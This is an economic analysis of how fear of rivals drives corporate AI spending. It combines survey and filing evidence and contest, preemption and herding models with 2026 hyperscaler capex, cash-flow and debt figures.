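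A fairer comparison would use AI spending as a share of revenue, among companies of similar size in the same sector and country. Until somebody publishes one, the experiment with companies in the European Central Bank's survey is better evidence than the regional table. In that experiment, companies that expected more investment from domestic peers raised their own investment plans, which is the opposite of what the table suggests.

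### How pressure reaches an adopter's budget

A rival's AI project changes an organisation's budget only if someone notices it, brings it up with management and gets money approved. *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (Übellacker, 2025) offers a rare description of these steps, although its subject is how employees' views of AI's weaknesses affect an organisation's readiness to adopt it. Übellacker interviewed seven people who introduce AI into organisations in Germany, Austria and the Netherlands.

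In the interviews, pressure starts when a competitor shows an AI application in public. This worries other companies partly because it implies that the competitor has been experimenting for some time, while they may not even have a prototype. Stakeholders then mention what "competitor X" is doing and ask what the company's own plans are and which processes it could use AI for. Advisers and investors spread the pressure further because they work with many companies and pass one company's example on to the rest. Clients also ask about AI. An interviewee from a professional services firm said that clients wanted to know what AI could do, which led the firm's experts to look into it.

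One interviewee called this "rather a push", as opposed to companies looking for good uses of AI themselves. The difference affects what a company buys. Managers who want to fix a slow process can judge whether AI speeds it up, while managers answering an investor need something to show, and a pilot project is often enough.

Boards have their own reason to ask about AI. Apotheker reports that more than half of the executives below chief executive in BCG's survey thought the chief executive or the board should resign if an inadequate AI strategy lost the company market share. A board that approves AI spending protects itself against the accusation that it lost ground to competitors by neglecting AI. If the money is wasted, the board faces milder criticism, at least while most of its competitors are also wasting money on AI.

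Pressure does not always lead to lasting spending. Übellacker's interviewees described companies that reject many ideas after checking the business case and risks of each. One interviewee gave a company with a thousand pilots and none in regular use as an example of failed adoption. Fear of a failed investment also held some companies back. In BCG's survey, 60% of chief executives had deliberately slowed the introduction of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions.

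The money for AI may also come from existing budgets. About a third of chief executives were putting at least 20% of their transformation budget into AI, and another third at least 40%. If Halden's board had already approved $100 million for modernising its systems, it could respond to pressure by moving $40 million of that to AI. A survey would then record a sharp rise in AI spending, even though Halden's total spending had not changed.

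Übellacker's seven interviews can show how pressure from competitors and investors might lead to AI spending, but not how often it does. He found his interviewees through his own contacts and an online community of AI enthusiasts. His list of interview themes follows the order of the interviews, which suggests that most of the account of competitors and investors came from one consultant who had advised several companies. This account is plausible and fits what executives told BCG, but nobody has measured how much of a typical AI budget comes from this pressure.

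### What the spending has produced

Company filings give limited evidence about results. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American listed firms, from 2016 to 2025. They took the paragraphs that mention AI from each company's 10-K, the annual report it must file with the American securities regulator, and had a language model score them from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means no sign of current use, 2 exploration, 3 use in particular products or processes, 4 full use with an expected financial result, and 5 AI at the core of the company's strategy and operations. They chose these filings because the law forbids materially false statements in them, which should limit exaggeration.

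The share of companies scoring 4 or 5 rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025. Technology companies made up two-thirds of that group. Most other companies were at an earlier stage, including 11 of the 13 banks, which scored 3. The scores agree fairly well with business customers' actual payments for AI products, with a correlation of 0.87 across industries in 2025.

Profits outside the technology sector followed a J-curve, falling at first and rising later. A score of 3 was associated with a net profit margin 2.7 percentage points lower than a score of 1, and a score of 5 with a margin 12.6 points higher than a score of 1. Companies at the earlier stage are paying for data systems and reorganisation before they get much benefit from them. Technology companies showed no clear dip, and their margins were about 5 points higher at the top score.

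Both the dip and the rise are uncertain. When Yu and colleagues compared companies only with others in the same broad sector and year, the dip shrank to 1.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. The rise remained, but only 19 companies outside technology had reached the top score. The rise is also too large to be plausibly caused by AI alone, since it would double the whole sample's average margin of 12%. Companies that were already becoming more profitable may have been the ones that could afford to reach the highest scores. The researchers treat their results as correlations.

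The study found no link between adoption and revenue per employee, and almost none between adoption and capital expenditure. Most adopters rent their AI from cloud companies and record the cost as an operating expense, so the weak link with capital expenditure does not rule out higher AI spending. Executives also report modest gains. In PwC's survey, 12% of chief executives said AI had both lowered costs and raised revenue.

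If the J-curve is real, a company that starts AI pilots to satisfy its investors and then loses interest would pay the early costs and never reach the later gains. This is a guess, because Yu and colleagues did not record why companies adopted AI. They gave the same score, 1, to filings that don't mention AI and filings that mention it only as something competitors are doing. Separating the two would roughly show which companies felt threatened before they adopted AI and what they did next.

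Other researchers have paid little attention to motives either. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) reviewed 44 recent studies of AI in companies and found that only four recorded what the companies were using it for. It groups these uses by purpose (efficiency, sales and the search for new ideas) rather than by motive. A company can automate its invoices because it expects to save money or because its rival has just done so, and the purpose is efficiency in both cases.

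BCG, Chatterji and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues all leave open whether projects driven by pressure do worse than those driven by confidence. Castellacci argues that researchers should study individual applications of AI instead of whole companies, since one company may have many applications with different aims. Motives may also differ between projects, so a chief executive's single answer about how AI investment feels can't show which projects came from fear. To find out, researchers would need to record the reason for each project when the company approved the money. If they asked afterwards, managers might remember the successes as confident decisions and blame the failures on pressure.

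## How one company's spending pushes its rivals to spend

Few executives could say how much their worry about rivals adds to their budgets, but economists can calculate it for a hypothetical market. They use the theory of contests, which covers situations where rivals spend money to win a prize and losers don't get their money back. *The theory of contests* (Corchón) gives lobbying, lawsuits, wars and patents as examples. The version below goes back to a 1980 paper by the economist Gordon Tullock. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a related formula for AI developers and adds the risk of a disaster that ruins every firm.

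### A market worth 100

Two companies compete for a market worth 100 in profit, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If company A spends *x* and company B spends *y*, A expects to make

100 × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

One more unit of spending raises A's expected winnings by 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)². A should keep spending until that gain falls to 1, the cost of the unit. The companies are identical, so they end up spending the same amount. Setting *y* = *x* gives 100/(4*x*) = 1, or *x* = 25. Each spends 25 for an even chance of winning 100 and expects a profit of 25. If neither had spent anything and a coin toss had decided the winner, each would have expected 50.

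With *n* companies, A's rivals together spend (*n* − 1)*x*, and the same condition gives *x* = 100(*n* − 1)/*n*².

| Companies | Each spends | Total spending | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

As more rivals join, each company spends less, but their combined spending uses up more of the prize's value. If twice the money buys twice the effort, five companies competing for a prize worth 100 spend 80 in total. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives a more general formula, under which they spend 40 if doubling the effort quadruples the cost, as it might when chips or electricity are scarce.

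If B spends *y*, A's best reply is to spend 10√*y* − *y*. Suppose B starts with a trial project costing 1. A's best reply is 9, B's best reply to that is 21, A's next is 24.8, and each soon settles at spending 25. People who talk about an AI race usually have this kind of escalation in mind.

Above 25, however, A's best reply shrinks as B spends more. If B spends 64, A should spend 16, and if B spends 100, A should spend nothing. A company therefore responds to a rival's increase by spending more if it is outspending that rival, and by cutting back if it is already spending less.

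People tend to spend more than these formulas predict. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites many laboratory experiments with this result, including some in which the participants together spent more than the prize was worth.

### What fear and belief add

Now suppose that the loser also loses 60, perhaps because its existing customers leave. If *p* is A's chance of winning, A expects

100*p* − 60(1 − *p*) − *x* = 160*p* − 60 − *x*.

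The −60 doesn't depend on what A spends, so A behaves as if it were competing for a prize of 160. Each company spends 160/4 = 40 and expects 50 − 30 − 40 = −20. Staying out would be worse, because the company would be certain to lose the contest and end up down 60. If both could agree to spend nothing, each would expect a gain of 20.

In general, when losing costs *L*, each company's expected payoff is (100 − 3*L*)/4, which is negative once *L* exceeds about 33. The companies still take part because staying out would not spare them the loss. An established insurer is in this position, since its customers can leave whether or not it buys AI. A company that could avoid the loss by leaving the market would do so, because zero is better than −20.

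With a prize of 160 and no penalty, each company would also spend 40, but would expect a profit of 40. A company spending out of confidence and one spending under pressure can therefore have the same budget.

Spending also depends on what the companies believe about the market. Suppose the leader gets 60 of the 100 and the follower gets 40. Each company is sure of 40 and competes only for the other 20, so it spends 20/4 = 5. If both believe instead that the market is winner-take-all, they compete for the whole 100 and spend 25 each, five times as much. If that belief is wrong and the market really divides 60–40, each company's expected profit is 50 − 25 = 25, instead of 50 − 5 = 45.

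That result requires both companies to believe that the market is winner-take-all. When winning is worth *V*₁ to one company and *V*₂ to the other, the first spends *V*₁²*V*₂/(*V*₁ + *V*₂)², a formula that follows from Corchón's result for unequal rivals. Suppose company A believes that the market is winner-take-all, so winning is worth 100 to it, while company B expects a 60–40 split, so winning is worth 20 to it. If each knows what the other thinks, A spends 13.9 and B spends 2.8. B would have spent 5 against a rival that also expected a 60–40 split, but it spends less against A because it has little hope of outspending it. A race narrative should therefore raise spending most when all the main rivals accept it.

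The fivefold figure depends on how much revenue the loser keeps, and companies can spend heavily even when they share a market. Corchón notes that the chance of winning can also be read as a share of the prize. If customers divide themselves between two companies in proportion to what each spends, the calculation is the same as in the first example, and each company spends 25 even though neither wins the whole market. Spending is lower in the 60–40 market because most of the revenue there does not depend on what the companies do.

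Companies' overconfidence in their own ability can lower or raise their spending, depending on how many are competing. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025), players overestimate how much their own effort counts. If two companies each count their own spending double, the formula gives 22.2 each instead of 25, because each believes it is already ahead. With five such companies, the formula gives 22.2 each instead of 16, and the total of 111 is more than the market is worth.

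The contest can also be applied to regions far from the AI frontier. Suppose two frontier developers have equal costs and a third company, in another region, pays more for the same progress. If its costs are one and a half times theirs, it spends 12.2 and has a one in seven chance of winning. If its costs are twice theirs, it should spend nothing, so a distant region would drop out of the frontier contest rather than run a smaller version of it. Fear of falling behind can keep the third company in the contest. If it alone would lose 60 by failing, it should take part until its costs reach 3.2 times those of its rivals.

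This applies only to companies that build models. Companies that adopt them, such as Indian insurers, can compete closely with each other even when they are far from the frontier.

### Preemption

In the contest, companies choose how much to spend. They also choose when, and fear of a rival can make them invest too early. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies two firms that can each adopt a new technology at any time.

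Suppose the technology gets cheaper every year. Being the first to adopt it is worth 10 after one year, 20 after two, 30 after three and 40 after four, and less after that. The second company to adopt always gets 20. A company that was sure of being first would wait four years. But its rival could adopt just before then and get nearly 40, leaving the company with 20, so the company should adopt slightly earlier. The rival can reason in the same way, which moves the date earlier until it reaches the end of the second year. Adopting first is then worth the same as adopting second, so neither company gains by moving earlier. The threat of preemption has brought the investment forward by two years and eliminated the advantage of being first.

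But Fudenberg and Tirole also found that both firms may wait and adopt late if the gain from moving first is small enough, and that this is the best outcome for the pair. In the example, if waiting and adopting together were worth 45 to each company, neither would move first to get 40.

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* explains that when an investment is uncertain and hard to reverse, waiting is valuable because the company may learn something in the meantime. A data centre is such an investment, and a company that rushes to build one gives up the value of waiting. Uncertainty about demand can also weaken the rivalry. In the model in *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, if demand is volatile enough, two firms invest together at the date that is best for society.

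Near the frontier, where several companies have a realistic chance of being first, the desire to preempt rivals should lead them to spend sooner. A developer in a distant region has little chance of being first with a leading model, so it has more reason to buy later at a lower price. It might still hurry to secure something scarce at home, such as a grid connection or a contract with the national health service.

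### Managers who would rather fail in company

Chief executives spend other people's money, and their careers depend on appearing to have good judgement. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that such managers may copy one another's investments and ignore their own information. In a comment on that paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) set out the full model and corrected one part of it.

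Here is their version with made-up numbers. Half of all managers are good judges, whose research into a project is right 90% of the time, and the other half are poor judges, whose research is right 50% of the time. Managers don't know which kind they are. Everyone initially gives an AI project a 60% chance of success. The first manager's research is favourable, and she invests. The second manager's research is unfavourable. The two findings are equally reliable and cancel out, so he still gives the project a 60% chance of success.

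The project has a 60% chance of earning his company 100 and a 40% chance of costing it 200. Its expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so he should turn it down. But suppose he cares only about his reputation, and future employers treat his decision as a sign of what his research showed. A manager whose research proves right has a 64% chance of being a good judge, and one whose research proves wrong has a 17% chance. If he invests, he will probably look right, and his expected reputation is 0.6 × 64 + 0.4 × 17, or about 45%. If he declines, it is only about 36%, so he invests and nobody learns what his research showed.

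In Scharfstein and Stein's version, these two reputations are equal, and the wish to avoid failing alone decides what the manager does. Good judges tend to see the same evidence and so make the same mistakes. A manager who fails along with the others may just have been unlucky, while one who disagreed with them looks like a poor judge. Scharfstein and Stein thought herding required these shared mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that it requires them only in the special case where the two reputations are equal, although shared mistakes do make herding stronger.

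Owners who care only about profit may copy rivals too, because a rival's investment is evidence that the technology works. Once enough companies have invested, that evidence can outweigh what any single company has learned for itself, and the rest follow. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023), in *Herding through booms and busts*, put this behaviour into a model of the whole economy, which produced a boom and then a bust when the technology was unproductive.

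Distance from the frontier matters less for herding than for the contest or preemption. Copying to protect a reputation should be most common where chief executives fear for their jobs. Japan would be a good place to look for it, since that fear was most common there in BCG's survey. Copying to learn should be most common among companies that know little about the technology. If such companies are more common in regions far from the frontier, spending there should follow the leading companies' spending after a delay, and fall after those companies cut back.

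### When falling behind discourages spending

Rivals in a long race can see who is ahead and adjust their effort. In the main model in *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro found the same in a two-stage patent race in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987).

A best-of-three version of the contest shows why. Two companies compete for 100, and the first to win two rounds gets all of it. If each has won once, the last round is the ordinary contest, in which each spends 25 and can expect a net gain of 25. In the second round, the company that won the first gets 100 if it wins again and can expect 25 if it loses, so winning the round is worth 75 to it. The other company can expect 25 if it wins and gets nothing if it loses, so winning is worth only 25 to it. The formula for unequal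 rivals then gives the amounts in the middle row.

| Rounds won | Leader spends | Follower spends |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0 (level) | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 1–0 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| 1–1 (level) | 25 | 25 |

The follower cuts its spending because winning the second round would only lead to another expensive round. The leader can then spend a little less.

Sometimes the follower gives up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues) describes a race in which even a tiny head start makes the rival drop out, because it can never overtake the leader. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) finds that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

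A follower stays in the race if it has a chance of overtaking the leader. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found two ways this chance can arise. The work may go through separate stages, so that a lucky breakthrough puts the follower in front, or the leader may see the follower's progress too late to respond. AI developers often have stronger models than the ones they have released, and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) Fudenberg and Koh treat the time before release as a delay in seeing a rival's progress.

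How long an early win counts also affects how much rivals spend. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) showed in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* that if only the number of wins matters, early wins discourage the follower so much that total spending stays below the value of the prize, however long the contest. If the winner must win many rounds in a row, a single defeat wipes out a lead, and total spending can come close to the value of the prize. AI would resemble this second kind of contest if each new generation of models made the previous lead worthless.

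A severe penalty for losing may also keep the follower competing. In the best-of-three example, a loss of 60 raises everyone's spending by 60% but leaves the follower well behind. However, Deng and colleagues cite a 2014 model by Gelder in which a severe penalty can make the follower do much better than the leader.

The laboratory evidence for discouragement is weak. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* reports a test of Harris and Vickers's 1987 model. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened.

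In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) looked for a similar pattern in real industries. In their model, competition reduces the profits of two firms with equal technology, so each has more to gain by getting ahead. A firm that has fallen behind makes no profit, and competition reduces what it would earn by catching up. If each innovation doubles productivity and firms can't copy, moving from full collusion to full price competition raises the research rate of firms with equal technology from 0.71 to 1.00 and lowers that of a firm that is behind from 0.52 to 0.41.

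They compared this with the American patents of 311 London-listed companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They gave more weight to patents that later patents cited, and took lower profit margins to mean more competition. Innovation rose with competition until margins, after the cost of capital, were down to about 5%, then fell as competition increased further. The curve was steeper in industries whose firms had similar technology, as the model predicts. Patents are only a rough guide to spending. With research spending the curve had the same shape, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

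If these findings carry over to AI, American and Chinese developers should spend most when they are nearly level, and a laggard's success should make both spend more. Developers in Europe, India or Japan should spend little on frontier models unless they see a way to leapfrog the leaders. Open-weight models would lower their spending further, because in the model of Aghion and colleagues, laggards that can easily copy do less research of their own and still stay closer to the leader.

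In BCG's survey, British companies reported high pressure, but few had large AI budgets. Most British companies are adopting AI in competition with domestic rivals rather than trailing in a race to build models, so discouragement at being behind in that race probably doesn't explain why so few have large budgets.

### Telling rivalry apart from shared demand

Companies might all spend more on AI at the same time because customers want more of it. Rising budgets alone can't show that fear of falling behind is the cause, because higher demand also gives companies more to compete for. Suppose two companies expect the leader to take 75% of a market worth 100, and each spends 12.5. They would double their spending if the market doubled in size, or if it stayed the same size and they came to believe that the leader would take all of it.

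The best evidence of a spending contest would be an increase in one company's spending that had nothing to do with demand, such as one caused by a tax break or cheap loan that only it received. If its rivals were responding only to demand, they would have no reason to spend more, and might spend less because the extra capacity would lower prices. In a contest, rivals already outspending that company would raise their budgets, and those spending less than it would cut theirs.

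Data centres that open before they have customers may be a sign of preemption, but a company that expects demand to grow would also build early because construction takes years. A better test would compare companies that face the same demand but differ in whether a rival could get in first. If fear of preemption matters, a cloud company with a protected home market should build later than one with several competitors. Investment at the same time is weak evidence either way, since rivals that wait for each other may also end up investing together.

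Researchers could test for herding by looking at how companies' spending changes after their own AI trials disappoint. A company responding to demand should spend less, whatever its competitors do. A hired manager protecting a reputation might keep spending if competitors do, while an owner who runs the company and can't be dismissed should be less likely to. Owners may still copy competitors in order to learn, so a similar response from owners and hired managers would point to learning rather than reputation.

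How much a company is discouraged from spending depends on the gap between it and its rivals. If a lagging developer releases a model that unexpectedly brings it close to the leader, both companies should spend more, even if the market has not grown. Such a release tests this prediction only if the new model does not itself attract many new customers, because a larger market could also explain the extra spending.

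Aghion and colleagues faced much the same problem with their British data. They allowed for changes that affected all industries in a given year and for lasting differences between industries. They then used policy changes that had increased competition in different industries at different times, such as the privatisation of steel in 1987 and the competition authority's 1986 intervention in brewing. Their curve hardly changed. Researchers could study AI spending in the same way if they found reforms or merger decisions that changed competition in some industries but not in others.

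The closest thing to such a test for AI so far is the randomised experiment by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues in the European Central Bank's survey. Companies that came to expect more investment from domestic peers planned more of their own. Shared demand can't explain this result because the experiment was randomised, but the experiment does not show which mechanism was at work. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, distinguish between people who act alike because others' choices affect their profits, because they want to protect their reputations, and because they learn from each other. All three could explain the result. The lack of any detectable response to foreign peers counts somewhat against learning, since a foreign company's investment is also evidence that AI works. It fits rivalry better because most companies compete mainly at home,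 although companies may also learn more from peers that share their language, laws and customers.

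## The infrastructure race among American technology companies

Large American technology companies fit the contest model better than most adopters. A few compete for the same customers, and each tells investors every quarter how much it plans to spend. Their capital spending has grown very fast since 2023, but growing demand alone could explain the rise.

### Capital expenditure since 2023

Alphabet's quarterly capital expenditure rose from $6.9 billion in the second quarter of 2023 to $13.2 billion in the same quarter of 2024, according to Fierce Network. It reached $24.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $51.4 billion a year later, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). This was a more than sevenfold increase in a little over three years. Capital expenditure took up 40% of revenue in the latest quarter, up from 23%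 a year earlier.

The other large companies have also increased their spending. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before. That quarter's spending was also equal to 84% of their total for 2024, which implies that they spent about $250 billion that year. Together they plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026.

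| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October | Spent in July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | about $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
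| SpaceX (with xAI) | – | up to $88 billion | – |

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now includes his AI developer, xAI. With SpaceX, the total for 2026 is up to $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This figure takes the top of every range, and some of the money presumably also pays for rockets and warehouses.

Spending plans grew during the year by more than analysts expected. In July, Alphabet raised its range from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, while analysts had forecast $187.8 billion on average, according to S&P Global (2026). In October, only Microsoft lowered its figure, by $5 billion, because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

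For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly", but neither gave a number. Evercore and Bank of America forecast AI capex of $1 trillion, and Fitzgerald thinks his four companies alone will probably reach that. Liu Jia (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, reports an industry estimate of $1.3 trillion. Even the lower figure would mean growth of at least 35% for the four companies.

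### What executives have said about investing too little

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, gave the best-known argument for spending too much rather than too little. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024) that July, a Barclays analyst asked whether the industry might be overbuilt within a year. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He said Alphabet could use any surplus elsewhere in its business, since the equipment had a long useful life, but failing to invest "to be at the front" had much worse consequences.

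His point about surplus equipment applies better to buildings than to the equipment inside them. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Alphabet's investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest went on data centres. Data centres have useful lives of seven to 40 years. The company estimates that servers and networking equipment generally last six years, so a server that stands idle for two years loses a third of its useful life.

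Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar comparison in September 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that he said misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate but that the risk was "higher on the other side", meaning the risk of building too slowly if superintelligence, AI that outperforms people, turned out to be possible. He didn't mention a rival in that remark, but being slow matters much less if nobody else is faster. In the same month, he acknowledged that many builders of railways and fibre-optic networks had borrowed too much and gone out of business when demand came late, according to Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*.

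On 3 December 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was "a lot of pressure to push things" because companies were competing with each other and needed to compete with "authoritarian adversaries". He counted Anthropic among the companies at risk of overextending themselves.

Other statements are about customer demand. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, attributed an 82% rise in cloud revenue to strong demand for AI infrastructure and services. Lake (2026), in *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*, reported that on 12 October 2026 Porat described the company as "capacity constrained", meaning that customers wanted more computing power than it could supply. Later that month Andy Jassy told investors that when Amazon's customers spend more on AI, they also buy more of its ordinary cloud services.

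The explicit comparisons of risk come mostly from 2024 and 2025, and the statements about waiting customers come from 2026. Demand may have caught up with the spending, or investors may have started asking different questions, since a company whose cash flow has just turned negative has good reason to talk about its customers. Competition also remained a topic in 2026. In July, Pichai rejected claims that Google was losing the AI race but conceded that it needed to improve at coding (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is not losing the AI race*).

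Some statements fit both categories. A customer who can't get capacity from Google may go to Amazon, so a shortage is also a competitive threat. Porat said of investment, "By the time you need it, it's too late." That is true of any building that takes years to finish, but a company that feared a rival would build first would also think this way.

Several executives also worry more about other companies' spending than about their own, though they can't all be right if their companies are counting on the same customers. In April 2026 Jassy denied that AI was a bubble, "at least for Amazon". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 1 September that he was worried about the world's plans for compute but not his own company's. He was referring to new "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. He thought some of them lacked both the revenue and the buyers for what they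 promised to build.

### The market reaction in October 2026

Four of the five companies had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Amazon had about minus $33.5 billion, Alphabet minus $9.1 billion and Meta minus $2.1 billion, and SpaceX's was also negative. Microsoft had about $18.6 billion. The four companies that Fitzgerald follows still had a combined free cash flow of $62.4 billion over the previous twelve months, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier.

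Alphabet reported its results on 28 October. Revenue had grown by 25% and cloud revenue had doubled, but the shares fell by as much as 13% the next day, erasing about $500 billion of market value (Subhani, 2026, *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*). They closed 12.6% lower, the company's worst one-day fall ever.

Investors had other reasons to sell Alphabet shares. Advertising revenue was lower than they had expected, and net income fell by 24%, mainly because of losses on its shares in other companies, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Changes in working capital, such as unpaid customer bills and a growing stock of goods, also used $17.4 billion in cash. Without them, free cash flow would have been about $8.4 billion, even with record capex. Some of that working capital may be AI spending, since Alphabet now sells complete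 systems built around its own AI chips and needs to stock them.

On Friday 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology, lost more than $1 trillion in value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the loss partly to the AI spending and partly to a weak forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Intel's shares fell 29% that day, according to Gulf Times' *Shifting AI market narrative amid dizzying capex projections* (2026). The $1 trillion does not include Alphabet's record fall, which came a day earlier.

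Amazon's shares fell by nearly 7% in after-hours trading on Thursday, although its cloud business was growing at its fastest rate in almost five years. Investors reacted more favorably to Microsoft, which had spent about $45 billion on capital expenditure instead of the planned $50 billion. But they may not have been rewarding restraint, because the shortfall came from late deliveries and Microsoft had also beaten expectations for cloud growth.

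### How investors can push for spending and then punish it

Zhang Yi, who runs the Chinese research firm iiMedia, told Liu that investors used to pay for AI's growth prospects and are now testing whether the spending earns a return. This is partly true, but the change was less sudden than it sounds, since the Barclays analyst was already asking about overbuilding in 2024. Investors also seem to have worried about too little spending and too much at the same time. In July 2026, when doubters were saying that Google was losing the race, Alphabet's shares fell by more than 6% the day after it raised its spending plan.

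Both worries can be reasonable. Suppose a cloud company plans a $50 billion data centre that investors expect to bring in $70 billion in today's money. The plan adds $20 billion to the company's value. Investors expect a competitor without such a plan to lose customers, so they sell its shares until it announces one.

A year later the first company has spent $30 billion. So many data centres are now on the way that investors expect prices to fall, and they cut their estimate of the project's income from $70 billion to $45 billion. The expected gain of $20 billion becomes an expected loss of $5 billion, and the company's market value falls by $25 billion. But the company should still finish the building even as its shares fall, because spending the remaining $20 billion will bring in $45 billion. Investors were right to welcome the plan, given what they knew then, and to sell later.

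The pressure to spend also depends on who owns the shares. An investor who owns shares in only one of the companies wants it to win customers from the others. An index fund owns shares in all of them and gains nothing when Google takes a customer from Amazon, so it would benefit if they all spent less on competing for customers. But it can't easily bring that about by selling one company's shares, and managers still have to explain why their company is growing more slowly than a competitor.

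A lower share price doesn't force a company to cut its spending if it can pay for everything from its own cash. It becomes more of a constraint once the company has to raise money.

### Debt, leases and long contracts

These companies have started to raise a great deal of money from investors. In the third quarter Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion by issuing notes and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. It bought back no shares, although it had been doing so a year earlier. Microsoft reportedly plans to raise about $25 billion in an American bond sale, its first in more than nine years. Liu reports that S&P Global Ratings expects six companies (the five above and Oracle) to have negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029.

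Lenders and shareholders have different interests in a risky race. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and owes $50 billion, which leaves its shareholders with $50 billion. It can make a bet that is equally likely to leave it worth $200 billion or $20 billion. Shareholders would want to bet, because they would end up with either $150 billion or nothing, an average of $75 billion. Lenders would not, because they would recover at most the $50 billion they are owed and might recover only $20 billion. Lenders who foresee this ask for higher interest, which makes it more expensive to stay in the race. Alphabet, with assets of about $1 trillion, is far from this position, but smaller cloud companies with large debts are closer to it.

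BCG considers the AI build-out more resilient than past infrastructure booms, partly because hyperscalers have paid for much of it from their own cash, according to *Who pays for AI's $2.6 trillion build-out?* (Estrada, 2026). Clark O'Niell, who leads BCG's work on AI infrastructure, told Estrada that a sustained shift towards debt would signal greater risk. The October results weaken BCG's argument about cash. The 70% fall in the four companies' yearly free cash flow suggests that such a shift has begun, though one quarter isn't enough to show that it is sustained.

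Leases can keep part of the build-out off a company's capex figures for years. Meta has committed to pay 20%, or about $8.2 billion, of the expected $41 billion cost of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas. Other investors are providing the remaining $33 billion. Meta will rent the buildings, starting in 2028 and 2029, and will owe years of rent whether or not it has a profitable use for them.

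At the end of September, Alphabet also had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet started. Together these total $1.08 trillion and extend past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). The total is more than five times Alphabet's planned capital expenditure for 2026, though it also covers energy and goods that Alphabet will resell.

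Such contracts make it harder to leave the race. If demand disappoints or competitors slow down, a company that has promised to buy chips and electricity until 2031 may save little by stopping, while one that pays for its data centres year by year can still stop. But signing such a contract doesn't show that a company fears falling behind, since a hyperscaler with a full order book would also want to reserve scarce chips and power early.

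### A contest, or a response to demand?

Much evidence supports the demand explanation. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39% to $46.0 billion, Microsoft's Azure by 48% to $33.2 billion and Google Cloud by 103% to $30.7 billion. Combined quarterly revenue from the three cloud businesses was about $39 billion higher than a year earlier. The growth is also profitable, with operating margins of 39% at Amazon's cloud business and 36% at Google's. Microsoft had $677 billion of unfulfilled commercial contracts, up 73% in a year. If the hyperscalers were building only because they feared falling behind each other, they would probably have much more trouble finding customers.

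These figures make the companies' growth look stronger than it is, partly because Google Cloud's includes sales of its AI chip systems. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that these sales were "a meaningful contributor". They may not recur next year, whereas customers who rent computing power pay every month.

The spending also takes years to reduce profits fully, because companies spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. Alphabet's depreciation in the third quarter was $8.4 billion, about a sixth of its capex. If it kept buying servers and networking equipment at its current rate of roughly $33 billion a quarter for six years, quarterly depreciation on that equipment alone would reach the same amount. Today's margins reflect the smaller investments of earlier years, and revenue will have to keep growing quickly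 to maintain them.

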